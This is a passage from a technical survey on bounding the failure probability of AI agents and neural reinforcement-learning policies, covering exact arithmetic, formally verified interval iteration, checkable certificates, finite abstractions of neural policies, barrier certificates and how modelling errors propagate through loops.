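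Exact arithmetic therefore works better with methods that don't approach the answer gradually. According to Hartmanns and Kaminski, Storm's exact mode divides the model into parts and combines policy iteration with an exact solver for linear equations. An alternative called rational search runs ordinary value iteration, looks for a simple fraction near the result and checks whether that fraction solves the equations exactly. If it doesn't, the iteration continues. For the retrying agent, rational search could try 1/10 and confirm that 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.1.

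Both methods are too slow for all but relatively small models. Hartmanns and colleagues report that SoPlex, a linear programming solver with an exact mode, crashed on numerically difficult models.

### Proving the program correct

Neither directed rounding nor exact arithmetic protects against programming errors, which can be hard to find by testing. For example, *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) points out that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that affects only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection.

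They wrote a version of interval iteration and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL. This is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematical proofs and a small core checks every step. They first proved that the algorithm's bounds are valid and converge when it uses real numbers. This part includes the repairs for end components and Haddad and Monmege's limit on the number of updates.

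They then replaced the abstract algorithm with more concrete versions, proving each time that the new version still met the specification. One of these steps replaced each real number with a floating-point number known to lie on the correct side of it. The last version is in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers translate into machine code.

The final theorem covers this LLVM program. If the input is a well-formed model with its end components already repaired, the program returns a valid lower and upper bound for every state. The theorem does not limit the width of the interval, because rounding may keep the bounds apart. A program that always returned 0 and 1 would satisfy the same theorem, so the usefulness of the bounds has to be tested by experiment.

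Kohlen and colleagues built the program into mcsta and ran it on 49 benchmarks with between one million and 100 million states. It reached an interval width of one millionth on every benchmark. It ran about as fast as two unverified versions, one with ordinary rounding and one with directed rounding, and used about 20 per cent more memory than the version with ordinary rounding.

Several parts of the process remain outside the proof:

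- the parser and the code that builds the model's states
- the repair of end components as carried out by mcsta
- a small piece of code that converts the model's fractions into floating-point numbers
- the compiler that turns LLVM into machine code, and the processor

The repair is probably the most worrying of these, given the earlier wrong results from mcsta's preprocessing. The team plans to build a verified repair using an existing verified algorithm for finding end components.

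### Checking the result instead of the program

Checking an answer is often easier than proving that the program that computed it has no bugs. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025), the model checker returns a certificate with its bounds. A certificate is a set of numbers that a much simpler program can use to confirm the result. The model checker can then use any algorithm, and even contain bugs, because the simpler program rejects a certificate that doesn't prove the bounds.

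A certificate for an upper bound contains one number per state. The checker updates the numbers once in exact arithmetic and accepts them if none increases. Optimistic value iteration uses the same acceptance rule.

Reversing the rule to accept any numbers that an update doesn't lower would not guarantee a lower bound. A value of 1 for every state would pass, even for the retrying agent's "finished" state, which keeps any value because it leads only to itself.

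A lower bound therefore needs evidence that the process can't circle forever without any chance of failing. The certificate provides it by giving each state a rank, which is either a whole number or infinity. For the minimum failure probability, the checker requires three things:

1. No update lowers a value.
2. Failed states may have rank 0. In any other state with a finite rank, every action has at least one possible successor of lower rank.
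3. Any state with a value above zero has a finite rank.

The following numbers certify that the retrying agent's failure probability lies between 0.0999 and 0.1001.

| State | Upper value | Lower value | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.1001 | 0.0999 | 1 |
| Failed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finished | 0 | 0 | ∞ |

One update changes 0.1001 to 0.100099 and 0.0999 to 0.099901, so both values pass. "Finished" has no successor of lower rank, so its rank must be infinite and its lower value must be 0.

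The ranks are enough for much the same reason that a model without endless loops has only one fixed point. If some lower values were above the true ones, all successors of a state with the largest excess would have the same excess under the least risky action. One of those successors has a lower rank, so repeating the step eventually reaches a failed state, where the true value is 1 and no excess is possible.

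A lower bound on the maximum failure probability is correct if at least one way of choosing actions is that risky. Each state with a finite rank therefore needs only one action with a successor of lower rank, but this action must not lower the state's value. Suppose the retrying agent can also wait, and a faulty program returns a lower bound of 0.5 on the maximum. "Wait" keeps the value at 0.5, so the update alone doesn't expose the error. "Try" gives 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.496, which is lower, so only "wait" is allowed. Because "wait" leads back to the same state, the rank has to be infinite, and the checker rejects the bound.

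### How well certificates work in practice

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and proved in Isabelle/HOL that valid certificates imply correct bounds. They also generated a verified checker from the proof. With a time limit of 15 minutes, Storm produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark problems using either exact policy iteration or the best version of interval iteration. Each method solved many problems that the other couldn't, and exact arithmetic was more practical than is often assumed.

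Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates. A rounding error in one state can be enough to invalidate a certificate, so an invalid certificate doesn't mean that the bounds are wrong. Directed rounding helped, and so did moving each value only part of the way to its updated value. The best version combined the two, setting each new value to 5 per cent of the old value plus 95 per cent of the update.

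Producing a certificate usually took up to twice as long as ordinary exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as ordinary interval iteration. Certification normally took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually ran out of time above 10 million states. The verified checker took a few seconds for models with about 100,000 states and usually under 30 seconds for a million, and much of that time was spent reading the input.

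On these figures, the verified program is the better choice for very large models, because it handled up to 100 million states at normal speed. Certificates are more flexible, because developers can change an algorithm without proving it correct again. Checking them also exposed bugs in Storm while the team was adding the feature. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the idea from a single failure probability to several requirements at once, including requirements on behaviour that continues forever.

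A certificate applies only to the list of states and probabilities that the checker receives. The code that translates an engineer's description into that list is still unverified, and checking a certificate cannot reveal a wrong probability in the description.

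## How is a trained neural policy turned into a finite model?

The methods in the previous sections start from a list of states and transition probabilities, but a trained agent is a neural network acting in some environment. If the environment has finitely many states and known probabilities, a program can make the list by running the network in every reachable state. Continuous quantities such as position and speed give infinitely many states, so the program has to group them, and the best-known models of this kind cover only a few steps. An alternative for longer horizons needs no finite model.

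### Running the network in every reachable state

*COOL-MC* (2022) introduced an open-source tool of the same name that connects trained networks to the model checker Storm. The user supplies the environment twice, as a simulator for training and as an MDP for verification. The tool assumes no formal relation between the two, so its results describe how the network behaves in the MDP, which may differ somewhat from the simulator.

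The tool builds the Markov chain outwards from the initial state. In each new state, it runs the network to choose an action and copies that action's transition probabilities from the MDP. It doesn't expand a state if later transitions can't affect the answer.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied the tool to a network that plans the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. A state records each bridge's condition on a scale from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), the year, and the remaining budget, which refills every four years. For each bridge, the network can do nothing, order minor or major maintenance, or replace it. At most 63 combinations of these actions fit the budget.

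The full MDP has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. The chain for the trained network has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and building and checking it took 51 seconds. Transitions fall much more than states because the chain keeps only one of up to 63 actions in each state. Under the trained network, the probability that a bridge fails within the 20 years is 0.0355, compared with 0 under the best possible policy. Gross warns that the deterioration rates are artificial, so the figures are of little use for judging real bridges.

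The size of the chain also depends on which probability is being computed. The tool needs only 5,174 states to find the probability that any bridge ever falls into poor condition (0.36), because the search stops as soon as one does.

This model has no loops, because the year is part of the state and a run can never return to an earlier state. Every run ends after about 20 steps, so ordinary value iteration gives the exact answer, apart from rounding, after about 20 updates. An agent whose state doesn't track time, like the retrying agent, produces a chain with loops and needs the methods of the earlier sections.

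The figure of 0.0355 applies to the network together with a rule in the simulator. If the network picks a combination that exceeds the budget, the simulator substitutes the first affordable one in a fixed order. A real maintenance system would need the same rule for the figure to apply.

An engineer can also change the network's input, build a new chain and recompute the risk. This can take much longer than the original run. When Gross fixed the year of the budget cycle in the network's input, building and checking the chain took about 30 to 42 minutes. In another test, Gross rounded the condition of one bridge to three levels before passing it to the network. The failure probability changed from 0.03547 to 0.03542, so this policy does not need precise inspections of that bridge.

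In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), the environment is a benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records, with 717 states and 25 combinations of drug doses. The model checker identifies each state by a number, but the network takes 47 medical and demographic measurements as input, so the tool looks these up before running the network. The resulting chain includes all 717 states, because patients arrive in many different conditions, but only 35,045 of the 112,821 transitions.

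The network's survival probability is 0.8751, which equals the maximum over all policies (the minimum is 0.633). This is not very surprising, because the network first learned to copy an optimal policy from the model checker, and a safety layer then replaced any suboptimal action during further training. However, the previous fluid dose was the network's most important input in 93.4 per cent of states, so the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That is optimal in the model, but Gross doubts that it would generalise.

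COOL-MC needs a finite action set and a policy that depends only on the current state, so the state must include any history the policy uses.

### Following only the likeliest action

The Markov chain for a stochastic policy must include every action the policy might choose in each state, weighted by its probability. COOL-MC originally followed only the most likely action in each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) compares this shortcut with building the full chain and with checking the whole MDP.

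The shortcut can miss all of the risk. Suppose an agent can attempt its task in two ways. A careful attempt finishes the task with probability 0.01 and never fails, while a hasty attempt fails with probability 0.01 and never finishes it. Otherwise, either attempt returns the agent to the same state. The policy picks the careful attempt with probability 0.9 and the hasty one with probability 0.1.

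At each step, this agent fails with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and finishes with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. These probabilities are the same as the retrying agent's, so it fails in one run out of ten. A chain that follows only the most likely action contains no hasty attempts and gives a failure probability of 0. Checking the whole MDP gives a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, which is correct for the environment but gives no information about this policy's failure probability. It also runs out of memory sooner because it must build every action in every state.

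### Boxes of states

Bacci and Parker call their 2020 method for continuous states MOSAIC. In its pole-balancing and pendulum examples, each command executes twice by mistake with probability 0.2, and nothing else is random. These examples need abstraction because the agent may start anywhere in a region, which contains infinitely many states. From one known starting state, a program could list every final state, because each step has two possible outcomes and seven steps lead to at most 128 final states.

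MOSAIC works with boxes, which give a range for each variable. To find where in a box the network picks a certain action, the program adds a layer to the network whose output is negative if the network picks that action and positive if it doesn't. It then computes lower and upper bounds on this output over the whole box. If the upper bound is below 0, the network picks the action everywhere in the box, and if the lower bound is above 0, it never picks it there. Otherwise, the program cuts the box in half along its longest side and repeats the check on each half.

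Once the action is the same throughout a part, the program calculates the next box by interval arithmetic. Suppose a cart's position is between 1.0 and 1.2 metres, its speed is between 0.5 and 0.7 metres per second, and a step lasts a tenth of a second. The next position is then between 1.0 + 0.05 = 1.05 and 1.2 + 0.07 = 1.27 metres. The new box contains every state the cart can reach, but also some that it can't. For example, a cart at 1.05 metres with a speed of 0.7 would have had to start at 0.98 metres, outside the original box.

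The finite model is an MDP in which each box is a state and each of its parts is a choice. A choice leads with probability 0.8 to the box reached by executing the command once, and with probability 0.2 to the box reached by executing it twice.

For any number of steps, the maximum failure probability in this MDP is an upper bound on the failure probability from every real state in the box, because the choices can be made to follow any real run. At each step, choosing the part that contains the real state ensures that the next box contains the real successor. A box counts as failed if it contains any unsafe state, so the MDP run has failed by the time the real run fails. The failure probability under these choices is therefore at least the real one, and the maximum over all choices is no lower.

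This argument does not show that the minimum is a lower bound, because the model counts a box with a few unsafe states as failed even when the real state is safe. For a valid lower bound, the program would have to count a box as failed only if all of its states are unsafe, and continue from all other boxes. The imitation would then never fail before the real run does, so its failure probability, and therefore the minimum, could not exceed the real one. The 2020 paper computes only upper bounds and leaves lower bounds to future work.

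The program improves an upper bound by splitting the risky starting boxes and rebuilding that part of the model. For the pendulum, the first model had up to about 160,000 states, and 50 rounds of splitting raised this to about 225,000. The pole-balancing model had up to about 75,000 states. The pendulum runs took roughly 50 minutes and the pole-balancing runs roughly 30, both with a horizon of seven steps. For some of the pendulum's starting boxes, the upper bound is 0, which proves that the agent can't fail from there within seven steps.

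### Interval MDPs for policies that randomise

When a policy randomises, splitting a box until the policy is constant no longer works, because the action probabilities can change continuously from one state to the next. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single probabilities in the finite model with ranges. The result is an interval MDP, which consists of:

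- a finite set of states, some of them marked as unsafe
- one or more choices in each state
- for each choice and each possible successor, either the number 0 or a range [a, b] with 0 < a ≤ b ≤ 1

At each step, one makes a choice and then picks a probability for each successor from its range, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This definition requires every range to start above 0, so the set of possible successors is known and only their probabilities are uncertain. Many other authors also allow ranges that start at 0.

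To find the ranges, Bacci and Parker use the scores that the network computes before it turns them into probabilities. The probability of an action is e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of e to the power of each action's score. For each action, a solver finds the highest and lowest scores that the network can give it anywhere in the box. Each search is a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables record which of the network's neurons are active.

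An action's probability is highest when its own score is as high as possible and the other scores are as low as possible. If the score for "left" is between 1 and 2 and the score for "right" is between 0 and 1, the probability of "left" is at most e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and at least e/(e + e) = 0.5. The true range may be narrower, since the two scores might not reach their extremes in the same state.

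If the probability range for any action is wider than a chosen threshold, the program splits the box again. To decide where to split, it samples 1,000 states in the box, computes the action probabilities at each, and picks the cut that best separates states with high probabilities from those with low ones.

### Which best and worst cases give valid bounds

An interval MDP does not fix which part of a box applies or the exact probabilities within their ranges. Each can take its best or worst case, which gives four combinations. Suppose a box has two parts and the horizon is one step. The probability of failing is between 0.01 and 0.02 in part A and between 0.05 and 0.08 in part B.

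| Part | Probability | Value | Valid for every state in the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | Worst | 0.08 | Yes, as an upper bound |
| Worst | Best | 0.05 | No |
| Best | Worst | 0.02 | No |
| Best | Best | 0.01 | Yes, as a lower bound |

Taking the worst part with the best probabilities gives 0.05, which is not a lower bound because a real state in part A might have a failure probability of 0.015. Taking the best part with the worst probabilities does not give an upper bound, because a state in part B might have 0.06. A lower bound for the whole box needs the best part with the best probabilities, and an upper bound needs the worst part with the worst probabilities. The value of 0.01 also needs the stricter rule for boxes that are only partly unsafe.

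Bacci and Parker prove that combining the worst cases gives an upper bound. They note that the worst part with the best probabilities is "not necessarily" a lower bound, though it may help to decide which boxes to split. Tools for interval MDPs commonly report these two values as a pair, so this is easy to overlook. The pair bounds the maximum failure probability when someone really makes the choices, but here the choices only represent missing information about where the system is.

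### What merging does to the bound

Like MOSAIC, the 2022 method unrolls a fixed number of steps from the starting region. Bacci and Parker mostly report the longest horizons they could check within three hours, which were 20 steps for a bouncing ball, 7 for a car following another car and 6 for a pendulum. Building the model took most of the time.

To keep the model small, the program can merge a new box into an earlier one that contains it. This saves work but loses information, because the run continues from the larger box and may reach places it couldn't reach from the smaller one. In the bouncing-ball example, the agent hits the ball with a paddle and fails if the ball stops bouncing. These are the results for the larger of two starting regions.

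| Shape of the regions | Merging | States | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | No | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Rectangles | Yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Octagons | No | 16,837 | 0 | 111 |
| Octagons | Yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |

The octagons prove that the agent can't fail within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 comes entirely from the abstraction. All four bounds are valid, but an engineer who saw only the second would probably reject a policy that is safe over this horizon. With rectangles, some regions grew so large that they contained most of the other states visited and eventually overlapped the unsafe region. Octagons fit the reachable states more closely because they can also have diagonal sides.

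In the car example, the upper bound for the same network ranged from 0.031 to 0.62. The lowest value came from octagons with narrow probability ranges and no merging, and took 152 minutes to compute. The highest came from rectangles with wider ranges and merging, and took 29 minutes. More general shapes, chosen to follow the boundaries between the network's decisions, did no better than octagons and did much worse when combined with merging. For the pendulum, the bound was 0.057 with or without merging.

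### Why longer horizons are hard

Without merging, the number of boxes keeps growing with the horizon. Each step can split a box into several parts, each part can have several successors, and the extra states introduced by interval arithmetic carry over to the next step. An infinite horizon therefore requires merging, so that the model eventually stops growing and runs return to existing boxes. But merging also creates false loops, such as the one that lets the cart stay in its box forever, and these can make the upper bound useless.

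An earlier method by Bacci, Parker and Giacobbe has no time limit because it finds safe regions that the agent never leaves, but it gives only a yes-or-no answer, not a probability. Another approach divides the whole state space into a fixed grid at the start and bounds the probability of moving between each pair of cells. This gives an interval MDP, which a model checker can also solve over an infinite horizon.

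Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) point out in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* that such grids require too much computation when the state has many dimensions, and that the transition probabilities are hard to bound if the dynamics are nonlinear. With ten cells per dimension, a grid over four variables has 10,000 cells, and a grid over ten variables has ten billion.

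### Bounding the risk without a finite model

The alternative is to find a function h that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

1. h is never negative.
2. h is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any other state, the average of h after one step is no higher than h now.

The probability of ever failing is then at most the value of h in the starting state. To see why, suppose the process stops when it fails. By the third condition, the average of h after k steps is no higher than its starting value. Runs that have failed by then contribute at least their probability to this average, since h is at least 1 for them, and the other runs contribute at least 0. The probability of failing within k steps is therefore at most the starting value. This holds for every k, so it also holds over an infinite horizon.

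Such a function is often called a barrier certificate. A random process whose value never rises on average is a supermartingale, and the bound is a case of Ville's inequality.

Optimistic value iteration uses the same test. For the retrying agent, h can be 1 in the failed state, 0 in the finished state and 0.1 in the working state, which proves that the failure probability is at most 0.1.

The argument also works with infinitely many states. Suppose that a robot in an endless corridor moves one metre away from a ledge with probability 2/3 and one metre towards it with probability 1/3. Let h be 2⁻ˣ at a distance of x metres, so that it equals 1 at the ledge. The average after one step is

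(2/3) × 2⁻⁽ˣ⁺¹⁾ + (1/3) × 2⁻⁽ˣ⁻¹⁾ = (1/3 + 2/3) × 2⁻ˣ = 2⁻ˣ

A robot that starts ten metres away therefore falls with probability at most 1/1024. One line of algebra proves this for all the positions, which no program could list. The bound holds however long the robot keeps moving, even if it loops forever, because the proof doesn't assume that a run ends.

Finding a good function is the hard part. A failed search proves nothing, since the policy may be unsafe or the search may have missed a suitable function. Even if one exists, its starting value may be far above the true risk.

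### When the agent should reach a goal

*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the basic method can only give a bound of 1. Gaussian noise allows arbitrarily large disturbances, and in the paper's example the system eventually leaves any bounded safe region with probability 1, so the bound is correct over an infinite horizon. But an agent that stops on reaching its goal has a lower risk, so the useful quantity is the probability of reaching the goal before failing.

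Cao and colleagues discuss a test that gives a lower bound on the probability of success and also needs only one function. The function must be at most 1 at the goal and at most 0 in unsafe states. In all other states, called undecided, its expected value after one step must be at least its current value. If the function is bounded and the process leaves the undecided states with probability 1, the probability of success is at least the function's value at the starting state.

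The test must require that the process leaves. Without this requirement, a function equal to 1 in a state where the agent waits forever would pass, even though that agent never succeeds. Endless loops cause the same problem in interval iteration, but here the setting is continuous.

With the goal and unsafe states swapped, the same test gives a lower bound on the failure probability. Two functions, one that doesn't rise on average and one that doesn't fall on average, can therefore bound the infinite-horizon risk from both sides without a finite model. Cao and colleagues mention earlier work that uses such functions to bound safety probabilities from both sides. The recent work on neural policies mostly aims to guarantee a minimum success probability, which bounds the risk from above.

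### Training a second network as the certificate

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, represent the function with a neural network and scale it differently. Proving a success probability of at least ρ requires the function to be at most 1 in the starting states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in the unsafe ones. Until the agent reaches the goal, the function must also decrease on average by at least some fixed amount per step wherever it is below 1/(1 − ρ). In a run that fails, the function rises from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − ρ), which happens with probability at most 1 − ρ. The average decrease also rules out the agent wandering forever.

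The method alternates between a learner, which trains the certificate network, and a verifier, which checks the conditions on a grid of states. The verifier extends each check to the surrounding cell using a bound on how fast the functions can change. If the check fails, the verifier returns states that violate the conditions, and the learner trains on them. The learner also adjusts the policy, so the policy that passes may differ from the original.

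The grid takes less computation than a finite model because the verifier doesn't use the transition probabilities between cells. But the grid has to be very fine if the function is steep. For a success probability of 99.9999 per cent, the function must be at most 1 at the starting states and at least a million at the unsafe ones. If the nearest starting and unsafe states are one unit apart, its slope must reach at least 999,999.

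Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of the function, which only has to rise to ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. They also calculate tighter limits on how fast a network's output can change. With both improvements, they could consistently verify success probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent, or a failure probability of at most one in a million, with no time limit. Their method assumes that the states and the noise are bounded, so a modeller would have to cut off the tails of Gaussian noise.

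The same approach exists for continuous-time systems. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains the controller and the certificate together and guarantees a success probability of at least 1 − 1/β, where β is a threshold in the certificate's conditions.

Mazouz and colleagues are more sceptical about neural certificates, because the programs that verify them can handle only simple network architectures. They also think a single function for all time has to be very complicated, which calls for a large network. They instead use polynomials and allow a different function for each number of remaining steps. Convex optimisation can find such functions, which may violate the average condition slightly at each step if the violation is deducted from the final bound. Deducting 0.0001 per step lowers the bound by only 0.01 over 100 steps, but by 1 over 10,000 steps, which leaves no useful bound.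 For an infinite horizon, the deductions must therefore fall to zero after some finite number of steps.

### Using the agent's own value function

Reinforcement learning often already produces a value function, which estimates the discounted future reward from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with a suitable reward, this function can serve as a certificate. Ordinary training followed by a check could therefore replace a difficult search for a certificate.

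Suppose an agent never fails and finishes with probability 0.01 per step. It receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the finished state, and the discount factor is 0.99. The finished state is then worth 100 and the working state about 49.7. After one step from the working state, the average value is about 50.3. The function "100 minus the value" therefore falls by about 0.5 on average at each step until the agent finishes, which proves that it finishes with probability 1.

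The theorem covers only requirements that the policy satisfies with probability 1, so it can't certify that the retrying agent fails with probability 0.1. The theorem holds for continuous states, but Abate and colleagues tested it on finite grid worlds, where they could solve for the value function exactly and confirm the results with PRISM.

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses discounted values to bound probabilities below 1. If a run earns a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, the discounted value can't exceed the probability of success, so it is a valid lower bound, but often a weak one. The retrying agent succeeds with probability 0.9, but at a discount factor of 0.99 its bound is about 0.45. At the same discount factor, an agent that always reaches its goal after exactly 500 steps gets a bound of 0.007.

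To compensate, Pan and colleagues divide the bound by an estimate of the average discount on successful runs. In simulated control tasks, the resulting policies met the requirement more often than those of competing methods, and at a lower cost. But the corrected number is an approximation and may exceed the true probability of success. Even the uncorrected bound is proven only for the exact value function, so a network trained to approximate that function would need a separate check.

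## Do the bounds still hold when the model of the environment is only approximate?

Even a narrow interval bounds only the model's failure probability. It holds for the real agent only if the model covers everything the agent and its environment can do, or if the engineer has bounded the model's error and widened the interval accordingly. An abstraction that covers every real run gives valid bounds, though they can be very loose, like the bound of 0.63 for a bouncing ball that can't fail within the horizon. Bounds from a model with slightly wrong probabilities may not be valid, and how far off they can be depends on how long the model's loops last.

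### How an error in one step reaches the final answer

Suppose the model and reality have the same states and the same absorbing states, and differ only in their transition probabilities, which are P̂(s, s′) in the model and P(s, s′) in reality. Let v̂(s) and v(s) be the probabilities of failure starting from state s in the model and in reality, respectively.

1. In each undecided state, the failure probability is the average over the successors, so v̂(s) = Σ P̂(s, s′) · v̂(s′) and v(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · v(s′).
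2. Subtracting the two equations and rearranging gives

   v̂(s) − v(s) = Σ P̂(s, s′) · (v̂(s′) − v(s′)) + d(s), where d(s) = Σ (P̂(s, s′) − P(s, s′)) · v(s′)

3. The term d(s) is the error from using the wrong probabilities for one step and the right ones afterwards. The other sum passes on the errors of the successors. Absorbing states have no error, so following the equation along the model's runs adds up d(s) once for every visit to an undecided state.
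4. The probabilities out of s add up to 1 in both chains. Whatever the model gives to some successors in excess, it must therefore take from others, and this amount is half the sum of the absolute differences. Since v lies between 0 and 1, d(s) can't be larger than this amount in either direction.

Let L be the model's expected number of steps before absorption, and let e be half the largest sum of absolute differences in any undecided state. Then

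|v̂ − v| ≤ L × e

If a program bounds the model's failure probability between a and b, the real failure probability lies between a − Le and b + Le. An engineer can compute L from the model alone, without knowing the real chain. The calculation should use an upper bound on L, however, because ordinary value iteration also approaches expected step counts from below and can therefore underestimate them. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) uses the same subtraction to prove that small changes in the probabilities have small effects, provided that no transition appears or disappears.

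For the retrying agent, L is 100. Moving a probability of x from finishing to failing raises the failure probability by exactly 100x, so the formula can't be improved in general. If x comes from the probability of staying in the loop, the increase is slightly less than 90x, because some of the runs that now fail would have failed later anyway. *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (2013) defines a "perturbation function" that describes how such probabilities depend on small changes in a Markov chain.

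### Why loops amplify small errors

The same subtraction works on the recursion for a fixed horizon of T steps. Each step adds at most e to the error, so the total error is at most T × e. If e is 0.0005, the error in the retrying agent's ten-step failure probability is at most 0.005, compared with 0.05 over an infinite horizon.

Results on continuous systems often have this form. For example, *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) restates an existing theorem for models that divide the state space into cells. The theorem bounds the difference between the real and modelled probabilities in terms of the cell size, the rate at which the transition probabilities vary, and a finite horizon T.

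Such bounds become useless as T grows, even though the actual error may not grow. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) describes cases in which the bound tends to 1 while the actual error tends to 0. The bound adds the largest possible error at every moment, even for runs that have already reached the goal and can't contribute any further error. Using L instead of T avoids this problem, because L counts only the steps that undecided runs take.

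Cutting off an infinite horizon and then applying the T bound doesn't help much. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses the expected conditional distance D, the average number of steps to the target in runs that reach it. A cut-off at 2(D + 1)/ε steps changes the probability by at most ε/2. The retrying agent's failing runs last 100 steps on average, so an ε of 0.02 gives a horizon of 10,100 steps. With an e of 0.0005, the T bound is 5.05, which doesn't constrain a probability because it is greater than 1.

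When a loop is slow, even the L × e formula requires very accurate transition probabilities. The slowed-down agent that leaves its loop once in a million steps has an L of one million. To know its failure probability to within 0.01 by this formula, an engineer would need every transition probability to within about one part in a hundred million.

### Four errors in the retrying agent

In the model, the agent fails with probability 0.001 and finishes with probability 0.009 at each step. If the real per-step probabilities are p and q, the real probability of eventually failing is p/(p + q). The table shows how much this can change when p and q are uncertain.

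| What is uncertain | Failing per step | Finishing per step | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| Each exit by 0.0005 | 0.0005 to 0.0015 | 0.0085 to 0.0095 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Each exit by 0.001 | 0 to 0.002 | 0.008 to 0.010 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Finishing may be impossible | 0.001 | 0 to 0.009 | 0.1 to 1 |

An error of one in a thousand per step makes a completely safe agent indistinguishable from one that fails in a fifth of its runs. In the last row, the upper bound is 1 because an agent that can't finish keeps running until it fails. The bound would still be 1 if the risk per step were one in a billion.

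The formula is less precise than the table. In the second row, the probabilities of both exits could be too low at once, which makes e 0.001 and gives a range from 0 to 0.2. The true range is half as wide, because the formula doesn't account for the direction of the errors. In an extreme case, the agent is half as likely as the model to fail or finish at each step. It takes twice as long but has the same overall probability of failure, while the formula allows an error of 0.5.

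### When the model omits a transition

Suppose the modeller doesn't know that the retrying agent can fail. In the model, at each step the agent either finishes, with probability 0.009, or stays where it is. A graph search finds no path to an unsafe state, so the program returns the interval [0, 0] without any updates. Exact arithmetic or a verified program would give the same result. If the real agent fails with probability 0.001 per step, it eventually fails with probability 0.1.

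The error formula can still help if the engineer allows for an unmodelled transition. The model's L is about 111, so allowing for one with probability up to 0.001 per step widens the interval to [0, 0.111]. The engineer has to get the 0.001 figure from outside the model.

In a loop without an exit, L is infinite and the formula gives no bound. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) gives an example with two chains, each with two states. In the first chain, the process stays in its initial state forever. In the second, it moves to the other state with probability ε at each step. The probability of ever reaching the other state is 0 in the first chain and 1 in the second, for any ε > 0. Similarly, a robot that stands still forever has a failure probability of 0 if the model treats standing still as safe, but 1 if each second carries a one-in-a-billion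 risk of being hit.

The same difficulty affects approximate bisimulation, which matches states whose transition probabilities differ by at most ε. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) shows that matched states can have very different probabilities of eventually reaching a goal, because a state with a small chance of reaching it can match one with no chance. Giving the states that can't reach the goal their own label rules out these matches, and a bound for the infinite horizon then exists.

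### Relative errors

If the model has the correct support, meaning that it contains exactly the transitions that exist in reality, there is a bound that doesn't depend on the length of the loops. Chatterjee measures the error by ratios. If every real probability is within a factor of 1 + ε of the modelled one, the failure probabilities differ by at most

(1 + ε)²ⁿ − 1

where n is the number of states. The result also holds for the minimum and maximum in an MDP, and for games.

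The proof uses a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell for the probability of leaving a set of states by a particular exit. The formula is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both sums of products of transition probabilities, with at most n factors in each product. Changing every probability by a factor of at most 1 + ε therefore changes the numerator and the denominator by a factor of at most (1 + ε)ⁿ each, and the fraction by at most (1 + ε)²ⁿ. For the retrying agent, the fraction is p/(p + q), which doesn't include the probability of staying in the loop.

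With relative errors of 5 per cent, the failure probability is at most 0.109 for both the retrying agent and the slowed-down agent, although the slowed-down agent's runs are ten thousand times longer. For rare events, it therefore makes more sense to require estimates to be accurate to within a few per cent than to a fixed number of decimal places.

The general bound is much weaker than the exact calculation. For three states and an ε of 5 per cent, it allows a difference of 0.34. It also weakens quickly as models get larger. For the bridge maintenance chain with 27,856 states, relative errors would have to be below about two parts in ten million to guarantee a difference below 0.01.

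Some growth in the error with the number of states is unavoidable, and Chatterjee gives a chain on which small errors add up in proportion to that number. Suppose a random walk starts in the middle of 21 positions, with an unsafe state at one end and a safe one at the other, and moves either way with probability 0.5. It fails with probability 0.5. If the real probability of moving towards the unsafe end is 0.505, it fails with probability 0.55, so a relative error of one per cent in the step probability becomes ten per cent in the failure probability.

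It is often realistic to assume that the support, the set of transitions with nonzero probability, is known. Chatterjee argues that engineers usually know which variables a step can change, even if they have to estimate how often it changes them. This seems optimistic for an agent in an open environment, because the transitions missing from the model are the events nobody thought of.

### Matching real runs to modelled ones

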